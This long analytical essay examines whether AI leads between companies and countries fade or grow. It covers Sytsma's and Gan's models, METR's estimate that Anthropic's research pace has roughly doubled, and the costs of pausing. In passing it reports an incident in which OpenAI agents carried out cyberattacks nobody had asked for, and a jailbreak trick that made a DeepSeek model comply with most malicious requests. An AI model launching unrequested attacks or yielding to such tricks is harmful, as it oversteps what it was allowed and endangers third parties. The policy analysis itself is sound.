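The number λz is always negative, because the follower gradually adopts AI too. If λx is also negative, the quality gap shrinks by itself as knowledge spreads. If λx is positive, the quality gap grows by itself because better AI speeds up AI research, as in an intelligence explosion. The other two numbers link the gaps. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI (β), and better AI leads to wider use (ρ).

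Suppose λx is negative, so that the quality gap would close if left alone. A quality gap of x pushes the gap in use towards ρx/|λz|, the level at which new adoption by the leader balances catching up by the follower. That gap in use adds βρx/|λz| a year to the quality gap, while diffusion removes |λx|x. The lead grows if the first amount is larger, which means

βρ > λx × λz

If λx and λz are both −0.2, for example, their product is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the gaps shrink by about 10% a year. When both are 0.3, βρ is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and the gaps eventually grow by about 10% a year, even though each gap would close on its own.

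A shortage of chips can break this loop. When hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, it also limits how much experience the leader gains. The leader then has to turn its extra income into extra hardware, and the lead grows only if βμ > λx × (λh + μ), where λh describes how fast the hardware gap closes by itself and μ how strongly extra income widens it. With λx and λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, β must be above 0.6. A β of 0.3, which was enough when chips were plentiful, is now too low, and the lead fades.

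### What the simulated percentages mean

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, randomly varying the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded to higher productivity. The table shows the outcomes after 20 years, with the figure for fast-responding investment first and slow-responding investment second.

| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but less than 100-fold | Leader's income at least 100 times the follower's |
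|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

The length of the head start made almost no difference to whether the lead eventually faded, because the equations are linear, so small and large gaps grow or shrink at the same percentage rate. A longer head start did let more leaders reach a 100-fold advantage within 20 years. In the runs counted in the middle column, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after two decades.

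About half of all runs reached the 100-fold gap, and λx was positive in 96% of those. Only 82 runs reached it without self-reinforcing AI progress, 80 of them by reinvesting income in hardware. In the other two, the loop between use and quality was enough without either. This was rare because growing use normally runs into a shortage of chips first. According to the online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

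These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in five draws out of eight, and in his model every positive value produces a growing lead. He based the upper limit on Eth and Davidson's scenarios, in which automation speeds up software progress three- to sixfold, and on his own assumptions that half of this progress matters for the quality gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. With an upper limit of 0.10 instead, λx would be positive in only a quarter of the draws. That change alone would double the share of runs in which the lead faded, from about 21% to about 42%.

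About 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of those with a negative λx. Whether a short lead turns into economic dominance in this model therefore depends mostly on whether AI progress feeds itself. Even the 5% depends on drawing β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1, a range Sytsma chose because there was no evidence to narrow it.

He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest package of measures, which slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion but in only 12% of those with one. The contrast is partly due to how he defined the package, which lowers λx by 0.06, too little to make a value of 0.3 negative. A stronger measure might do better, if one is possible.

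Several simplifications make dominance easier in the model than it would be in reality. The two blocs have no allies or third countries to turn to, and the parameters never change. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some leads that grow without limit in the model would level off, though perhaps at a very large gap. In the model, AI also always does what its operators want.

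### If leaders stop releasing models and followers automate too

A leader that kept its best models to itself would close some routes of diffusion, especially distillation through customer accounts. But researchers could still change employers, spies could still steal methods or weights, and the follower could still learn from any less secretive company ahead of it. One company's secrecy would therefore lower δ, but probably not to zero.

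If the leader halts at the start of the takeoff, halving δ lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to only 14.9. Halving δ matters more if both sides race. The next table gives solutions to Gan's equations at the moment the leader reaches level 1, for followers that all start six months behind.

| Follower | Gap at month 18 | Lag at month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 0.64 | 5 months |
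| Diffusion twice as fast | 0.49 | 3 months |
| Diffusion half as fast | 0.78 | 8 months |
| No diffusion | 1.01 | 19 months |
| No diffusion, a tenth of the leader's compute | 0.93 | 14 months |
| No diffusion, half the leader's compute | 0.71 | 6 months |
| No diffusion, the same compute as the leader | 0.39 | 2 months |

In the baseline, diffusion shortens the lag slightly during the takeoff, but the gap still grows elevenfold. Without any diffusion, the baseline follower hardly advances, and its AI has still not reached level 0 when the leader's reaches level 1. That would be a very large lead, close to what proponents of the winner-takes-all assumption expect.

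However, this follower does its own research as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's compute, while the estimates mentioned earlier put Chinese compute at about 1% to 10% of the American total. Unless China is near the bottom of that range, Gan probably overstates how much the follower depends on diffusion. Without diffusion, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would end up 14 months behind instead of 19.

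These figures already include the follower's automation, because Gan assumes that the follower's research speeds up with the capability of its AI, as the leader's does. How much this helps depends on compute. With half the leader's compute, the follower stays exactly six months behind without copying anything. With equal compute, it closes most of the lag without copying, because it reaches each level of capability later and by then has more chips than the leader had at that level. Secrecy therefore protects a leader mainly against rivals that are short of compute.

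The least certain assumption may be that δ stays constant. The leader's research speeds up tenfold for the same compute over the takeoff, while the follower closes the same 10.6% of the gap each month. Kokotajlo made a similar assumption in 2019, when he argued that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. But a follower's AI could read papers, reconstruct methods from hints and search stolen files much faster than people can. If that merely doubled the speed of diffusion, the follower would finish about three months behind instead of five.

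## How far AI already speeds up AI research

A follower's chance of keeping up depends partly on how much the leader gains by automating its research. In 2026 companies began to publish figures on this, but these measure different things. AI can do much of a company's research work without making its progress much faster. Even if progress does speed up, it may do so only once. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in the company's AI would have to bring the next one sooner. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, therefore separate the extent of automation from its effects, on which they found little data.

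### How much of the work AI does

As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had put the share at over 80% in May. Chan and colleagues note that AI generated about half of Google's new code early in the year. But research also requires choosing questions, designing experiments, keeping large training runs going and interpreting results.

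Anthropic's broader measure, which covers these tasks too, rates work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, "AI collaborates", AI agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, while humans make the decisions and fit the pieces together. In August 2026, more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at this level or above. Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures depend on how well Claude can judge its own independence.

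Extrapolating from so short a series is risky. A straight line through the February and August figures gives about 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year after that. An S-shaped curve through the same two figures gives more than 90% by February 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and nearly all of it to be automated by the end of that year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors.)

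In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. AI therefore supplied 85% of the total working time, but this measure counts a day an agent spends on a failed approach the same as a day spent on a successful one. OpenAI also publishes agents' success rates for different kinds of task, though not how independently they worked. These figures don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has automated more.

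### Why the share of work says little about speed

A process with several stages can only go as fast as its slow stages allow. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, expresses this as

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that the accelerated work took and s is how much faster that work has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If it did 90% instantly, research would be ten times as fast. The last few human tasks therefore matter far more than the first few.

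Anthropic has found that Claude spends around 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input. If people answered at once, a session could finish in as little as a fifth of the time. Pistillo and colleagues expect this kind of delay to push companies to let AI make decisions as well as carry them out. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people contributed little besides the overall direction.

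The same law explains why employees can feel they have sped up much more than their company has. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026. If they were 12 times as fast at tasks that used to take 55% of the time, and no faster at the rest, the whole process would be about twice as fast.

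The polls are poor evidence even about individuals, because staff voted with emoji reactions and nobody checked their answers. METR, which measures time horizons, had criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative (METR, 2026). Chan and colleagues suggest randomised trials comparing researchers' work with and without AI, which would be more reliable but much more expensive.

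### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The benchmark data included three unreleased models that Anthropic had trained since the summer. METR did not test those models itself.

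Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. Progress could be slower on open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

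The public part of the argument rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A month or two before this estimate, the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it includes the newest unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

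The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make its later pace look more impressive. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration, so the case for a doubling depends heavily on METR's other evidence.

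Most of that other evidence is secret, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR disclosed that it took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. METR's public conclusion is therefore best treated as expert testimony. It is better evidence than a company's account of itself, but outsiders can't reproduce it.

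### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, perhaps 80%. This is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

In the interviews, one researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster pace. Both could be right. A larger staff with better tools produces more experiments than either change would alone, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between AI and hiring.

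The timing also makes it doubtful that autonomous AI caused the acceleration. The faster pace began in October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February 2026, so work that Claude led cannot have caused the early part of the acceleration. AI that helped human researchers could have, and METR's interviewees said that AI was speeding up research mainly through such help. Until recently, the share of work that AI led was probably a poor guide to how much AI was speeding up research.

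### Whether Anthropic and METR disagree

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling, according to Brinsa. METR's estimate of a factor of two is for the total speed-up, of which AI is only one cause. If AI accounts for 80% of it, AI alone has made Anthropic 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, depending on whether the causes add up or multiply. This is consistent with Anthropic's report. Anthropic was also assessing its models of mid-July, while METR's estimate is for October.

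The dispute is about how the public report presented the evidence. Brinsa says the private version gives an estimate of the speed-up just below two, describes it as more likely too high than too low, and also describes a true figure above two as plausible. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

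The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, attach consequences to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, speaking for herself, thought that by the autumn Anthropic had also crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might soon cross that threshold. Since METR would accept a total from 1.3 to 3, AI's own contribution could be from about 1.2 to 2.6, and the evidence isn't enough to tell whether it is above or below two.

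Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it benefits if investors believe that its research is accelerating, but it also has a reason to report a figure below a threshold that would bind it. Its public figure was lower than what it discussed privately, which suggests that the second motive, or simple caution, was stronger in August.

### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

A lasting doubling of the pace would matter, but it would not be an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, uses that term for AI compressing years of progress into months or less. Making three years of progress in six months would require a sixfold speed-up.

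It is harder to say whether the speed-up will keep rising beyond a factor of two. Suppose, as a simplification, that AI went from not speeding up research to doubling its pace over the two years' worth of progress that Anthropic has just made. The table compares three ways the speed-up could respond to further progress, measured in years at the old pace.

| The speed-up from now on | Progress in the next 12 months | Progress in the next 24 months |
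|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Rises by 1 with every two years' worth of progress | 2.6 years | 6.9 years |
| Doubles with every two years' worth of progress | 3.4 years | No limit after about 17 months |

The last row is a software intelligence explosion, which would slow down as it approached some physical limit. All three rows start from the same point today. After another year the first two would still be hard to tell apart, because METR's confidence interval for the past year runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

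Statistical tests can rule out some false alarms, though they don't remove this difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits eight curves to each series, the simplest a straight line, and repeats this with four ways of selecting the models. One of the four draws straight lines between successive record-setting models, so that a developer doesn't appear to progress faster just because it releases models more often. Recent data on Anthropic's released models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, followed by a return to the old pace. Mowshowitz and Brinsa both point out that adding the unreleased models makes a lasting change of pace more plausible.

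The current limits of automation are some evidence that an explosion is not already under way. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. People still choose the research directions and approve the large training runs. But researchers described "signs of life" in more autonomous work, and METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. The public can't examine the analysis because Anthropic redacted it.

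In its May review, METR had objected that Anthropic was overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, and METR later found roughly that. Forecasters had expected less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He may be right, but the extrapolation assumes something like the last row of the table, and the data so far cover only one year and show only one change of pace.

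### Whether automation has widened the gap between companies

The winner-takes-all assumption depends on whether automation speeds up the leader more than its followers. METR measured only Anthropic, so its report doesn't test this directly, but it does include one comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. If these were the true figures for Anthropic and for the field, and both had started from the ECI's average pace of 14 points a year, Anthropic would now be gaining about 7 points a year on everyone else. But METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

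Catching up could also account for part of Anthropic's acceleration. In April 2026 its best released model was 5.8 ECI points behind OpenAI's, and in November it was 5 points ahead. If OpenAI kept to the average pace in between, it gained 7 or 8 points while Anthropic gained about 18. This comparison overstates Anthropic's gain, because Anthropic had a stronger unreleased model in April and Epoch changed its scoring method in the meantime. Even so, a company can double its own pace by catching up and taking the lead, without the frontier moving any faster. Up to September the ECI frontier was still advancing at about the same rate as in late 2024. Claude Fable 5.2, released 11 days after METR finished its work at Anthropic, scored at the top of the range this trend predicted, which is consistent with either a modest acceleration or luck.

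If automation explains Anthropic's recovery, then it helped a company that was behind, at least among released models. For the winner to take all, automation would have to favor the leader instead. Since June, Anthropic and OpenAI have traded the lead, and neither has kept it for long, though both were automating their research heavily throughout.

A company's lead could still be growing unseen if its best models are unreleased. Anthropic had trained three such models between the summer and October, and its researchers could use the best one long before any customer could. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that companies run their models with thousands of times more compute than outside users do, so even the same model is more useful inside the company. But nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows what unreleased models those companies have. Without comparable measurements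 at its rivals, a measured acceleration at one company is not evidence of a growing lead.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company redacted the causes of the speed-up because publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He evidently thinks that other developers could adopt at least some of the methods behind the speed-up. If so, Anthropic's advantage from those methods might last only as long as they stay secret, and employees who leave would take much of that knowledge with them. But his statement is weak evidence, because he also called the information commercially sensitive, which companies say about many things.

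### Whether it has widened the gap between countries

The lag data allow a rough test of whether the frontier has sped up while Chinese developers have not. Suppose the frontier had doubled its pace in October 2025, from 14 to 28 points a year, while the best Chinese developers started 8 points behind and kept to the old pace. A year later they would have been 22 points behind, a lag of more than nine months at the frontier's new pace. Epoch's latest estimate, for GLM-5.3, is six to seven months. Either the frontier has not doubled its pace, or Chinese developers have sped up as well. The test is weak, because different methods of measuring the lag disagree by about as much as this gap of two or three months, and because the data again leave out unreleased American models.

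Any effect of automation is easiest to isolate in the first half of 2026, because American companies had not yet tightened their defences against distillation and the rule on rented chips was not yet in force. The average open-weight lag in those months was only one month and 1 point larger than in the period to October 2025. A slight American acceleration would produce an increase of that size, but the increase is also well within the margin of error. From October onwards, the restrictions and any effect of automation would both widen the gap, and the lag data can't separate them.

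None of the automation figures above covers a Chinese developer. The most specific public account is Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba used Claude for AI research. Anthropic's list of alleged misuse is much weaker evidence than a measurement would be, but it suggests that Chinese companies were also automating some of their research, partly with American models. Their own open-weight models were only a few months behind on programming benchmarks, so they probably had usable coding agents even without Claude.

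Chips may matter more than the quality of the agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. They also cite an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown for the estimate that a company staffed by the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the compute, would probably make less progress than a frontier company does today. Using automated researchers is in effect hiring thousands of brilliant people. If the estimate is right, a Chinese company could build agents as good as Anthropic's and still fall behind because it lacked the chips to run them and their experiments. The outcome is much less clear for a company with a tenth of the compute.

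## What a lead of months means for racing and for pausing

A lead of a few months can support arguments both for and against racing. If leads fade that quickly, racing can't secure the long-term future and gains little that lasts. But if a rival is only months behind, whoever pauses may lose the lead, so haste seems necessary. Both arguments rest on the same measurements, but on different assumptions about automation and the rival.

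### Two conclusions from one measurement

The argument against racing depends on followers continuing to catch up even when AI systems do most AI research, so that a company that loses the lead can win it back, as Google did on the Artificial Analysis index in the autumn of 2026. It also depends on no rival using a lead of a few months to do something irreversible.

The argument against pausing assumes that the rival keeps its pace when the leader slows down. It also depends on the lead mattering, so people who fear losing it assume, often without saying so, that leads will at some point stop fading. In the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, leads stop fading when AI research no longer depends on human researchers.

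It is consistent to think that leads are short now and will be decisive later, but this doesn't justify haste at all times. On this view, the country that leads when the threshold arrives gains the decisive advantage, and one that falls behind two years earlier has time to recover. A pause would most endanger a country's lead just before the threshold, which is also when it may do the most good. In Gan's illustrative takeoff of 18 months, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

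President Trump has opposed slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such a victory is possible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and don't expect a lead in models to be decisive. If they are right, a country that slows down for a few months loses some income but probably not its security.

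### How far a leader could slow down

Dario Amodei wants the United States to slow down without losing its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues for slowing because AI increasingly helps build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he argues, even "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

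Qian also quotes Amodei's view that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes. If American companies slowed down by more than that, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. He would like one or two years, but Chinese models have trailed by only about seven months on average. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to lock in would be just about enough.

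Anthropic's *2028* paper argues that the longer lead would be safer, because in a neck-and-neck race companies would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. In the paper's favourable scenario, China can't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by their policies, the answer was "the larger, the better". Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI, because worries about China don't depend only on the measured gap. For example, some people cite Chinese researchers returning to China, although 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

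We can answer the question roughly if we know how much the follower learns from the leader. The table assumes an 8-point gap on the ECI and a normal pace of 14 points a year for both sides. One column assumes the follower relies entirely on its own research, and the other uses Gan's rate of diffusion.

| | Own research only | With Gan's rate of diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Leader halts | Follower draws level in 7 months | Follower draws level in 12 months |
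| Leader goes at half speed | Follower draws level in 14 months | Follower never draws level |
| Gap needed for a one-year halt | 14 points | 8 points |
| Gap needed for a two-year halt | 28 points | 35 points |

At Gan's rate of diffusion, the present lead would just about allow a one-year halt. A two-year halt would need a lead of at least two years of frontier progress, which no country has ever had. Slowing to half speed is much safer for the leader than halting. If the follower gains only 0.32 points a month from its own research, it can't overtake a leader that gains 0.58.

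However, slowing down shrinks the lead that would protect the leader if it had to stop later. With the leader at half speed, the gap would settle at about 2.5 points, which the follower could close in under six months if the leader then halted. These calculations also assume steady speeds, so they are a poor guide to a takeoff.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to escape the wind. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. That advantage should produce a 13-month lead, but Chinese developers recover about six and a half months of it through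 distillation. ChinaTalk adds that followers benefit in other ways, such as buying training data more cheaply a few months later.

The figure of 13 months is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, as assumed earlier, a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of only about ten months.

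ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes companies test new models for longer before release. Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or even widen. But the companies testing their models could keep building stronger ones in the meantime, which could leave one of them with a larger private lead. The rule would protect the public from untested products, but it would do less about the danger Amodei describes.

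*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, also lists a slower China among the benefits of slowing American companies, since the models China could distil would be less capable and the algorithms it could steal would be worse. In Gan's model, however, some domestic rules lower the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world, because they delay the leader mainly at the end of the takeoff, when the follower has very capable AI of its own and can catch up. Rules that spread the delay more evenly avoid much of this problem.

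### A pause that both sides join

The leader has less to lose by slowing down if the rival slows down too. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends an agreement to do this, called Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Gan summarises the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They halt frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and large training runs take place only where inspectors can see them.

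The halt is meant to be temporary and to allow safety research. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* contrasts it with "Plan S", a complete and permanent pause, which the forecasters don't favour. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers" but that enjoying the growth requires avoiding the risks.

An agreement only works if each side can respond in time when the other cheats, and Gan finds that this gets harder the longer the pause lasts. Both sides keep adding chips, so a secret project by the follower could reach the frozen frontier in 12 months at the start of the pause but in only 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors would have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more. With the costs and benefits Gan assumes, cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to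 32 months, far short of Plan A's five years. Since growing compute causes the problem, a treaty that also capped the number of chips should last longer.

A short lead makes such an agreement harder to police. Gan calculates that deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, because that follower could catch up quickly. This somewhat supports Anthropic's view that talks with China would go best if the United States had a large lead.

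But a rival has little reason to accept limits if it thinks they are meant to keep it behind. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American hegemony. The proposal does combine international coordination with strict controls on chips. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than letting inspectors into data centres.

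### Why a vast prize doesn't settle the question

Whether a slowdown is worth some loss of lead depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe and how bad it would be if the rival came first. When everyone faces the same risk, the size of the prize cancels out of the comparison. It still does in a more realistic version, where the leader's caution helps only if the leader arrives first:

value = [p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × v] × V

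Here p is the leader's chance of arriving first, q is the chance of catastrophe if it does, and r is the chance of catastrophe if the rival does. A future shaped by the rival is worth a fraction v of the prize V.

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose the prize is a quadrillion future lives, the leader is about seven months ahead and r is 30%. The last three columns show the value of each choice as a share of the prize.

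| Slowdown | Leader arrives first (p) | Catastrophe if it does (q) | Value if v = 0 | Value if v = 0.5 | Value if v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 63% | 66.5% | 69% |
| 3 months | 85% | 25% | 64% | 69% | 73% |
| 6 months | 65% | 21% | 51% | 64% | 73% |
| 12 months | 20% | 15% | 17% | 45% | 67% |

If v is 0.5, racing is worth 665 trillion lives and a three-month slowdown 690 trillion, so slowing down is better by 25 trillion. Now suppose AI is much safer, so that r is 5% and a three-month slowdown cuts q only from 5% to 4%. Racing is then worth 902 trillion lives and the slowdown 887 trillion, so racing is better by 15 trillion. The prize is the same in both cases, and making it a thousand times larger would multiply both differences by a thousand without changing which choice is better in either case.

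The table also shows how the two sides in this debate reach different conclusions by assuming different values of v. If leads fade, the future turns out much the same whoever was briefly ahead, so v is close to 1 and a fairly long slowdown does little harm. If the winner takes all and the rival would use its victory terribly, v is close to 0 and slowing down by six months is a serious mistake. Even then, a three-month slowdown is slightly better than none on these numbers.

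A longer lead is valuable partly because the leader can use some of it to slow down. If the leader could slow down for six months and still have an 85% chance of arriving first, that choice would be worth 72% of the prize with v at 0.5, more than any option in the table.

People who expect a high risk of catastrophe should accept losing much of a lead to reduce that risk. In an example that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, racing through the takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Government limits on risk cut this to 40%, which raises the chance of survival 2.4-fold, from 25% to 60%. If the chance of winning is 90% without the limits, they are worth accepting as long as it does not fall below 37.5%, even if a rival's victory would be worth nothing. These percentages are judgements, and most of the disagreement is about them.

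Chinese developers' safety practices also affect r. Anthropic says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests after a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. However, that test measures misuse, not loss of control, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident were American.

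There is less evidence about v. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts more than demonstrates that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. He asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If China responded with sabotage or war, a longer lead would bring dangers that the formula leaves out.

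### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026 while its closest competitors were only weeks or months behind. In August, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

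Any setback from the August pause is too small to measure with the ECI. At the frontier's average pace, two weeks of progress is about half a point, while the scores are uncertain by several points. OpenAI took the lead with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that about a week later, OpenAI had so many users that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan for lack of computing capacity. But Astra was probably almost finished when the pause began, so any setback would appear in later models.

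The second pause was more serious. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models until it had better safeguards, and a few days later it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). On 9 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead, 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI might well have lost the lead even without the pause. GPT-6.1 would have had to beat its predecessor by more than 5 points to stay ahead, and the median record-setting model gains only 2. At the average pace, making no progress for the six and a half weeks from the start of the pause to 9 November would have set OpenAI back about 1.7 points, a third of Anthropic's margin. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so the pause probably delayed it by weeks without removing it from the frontier, although the damage to its research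 could take longer to appear.

Anthropic's costs are harder to estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He is not a neutral source, and his claim covers the company's whole history, so it is little evidence about 2026.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day version of the "speed limit" on AI building its successors that Amodei wants to write into law. If new models come three to six months apart, halting all work on the next one for 14 days would lengthen each cycle by 8 to 16%. The actual delay should be shorter, because staff and older models can keep working. Anthropic adopted the rule while it led by about four months of progress, so the delay put its lead at little risk.

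Neither company wants to keep slowing down alone. Amodei proposes letting a government agency block the training of models whose safeguards are too weak. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that they don't say who would enforce these limits.

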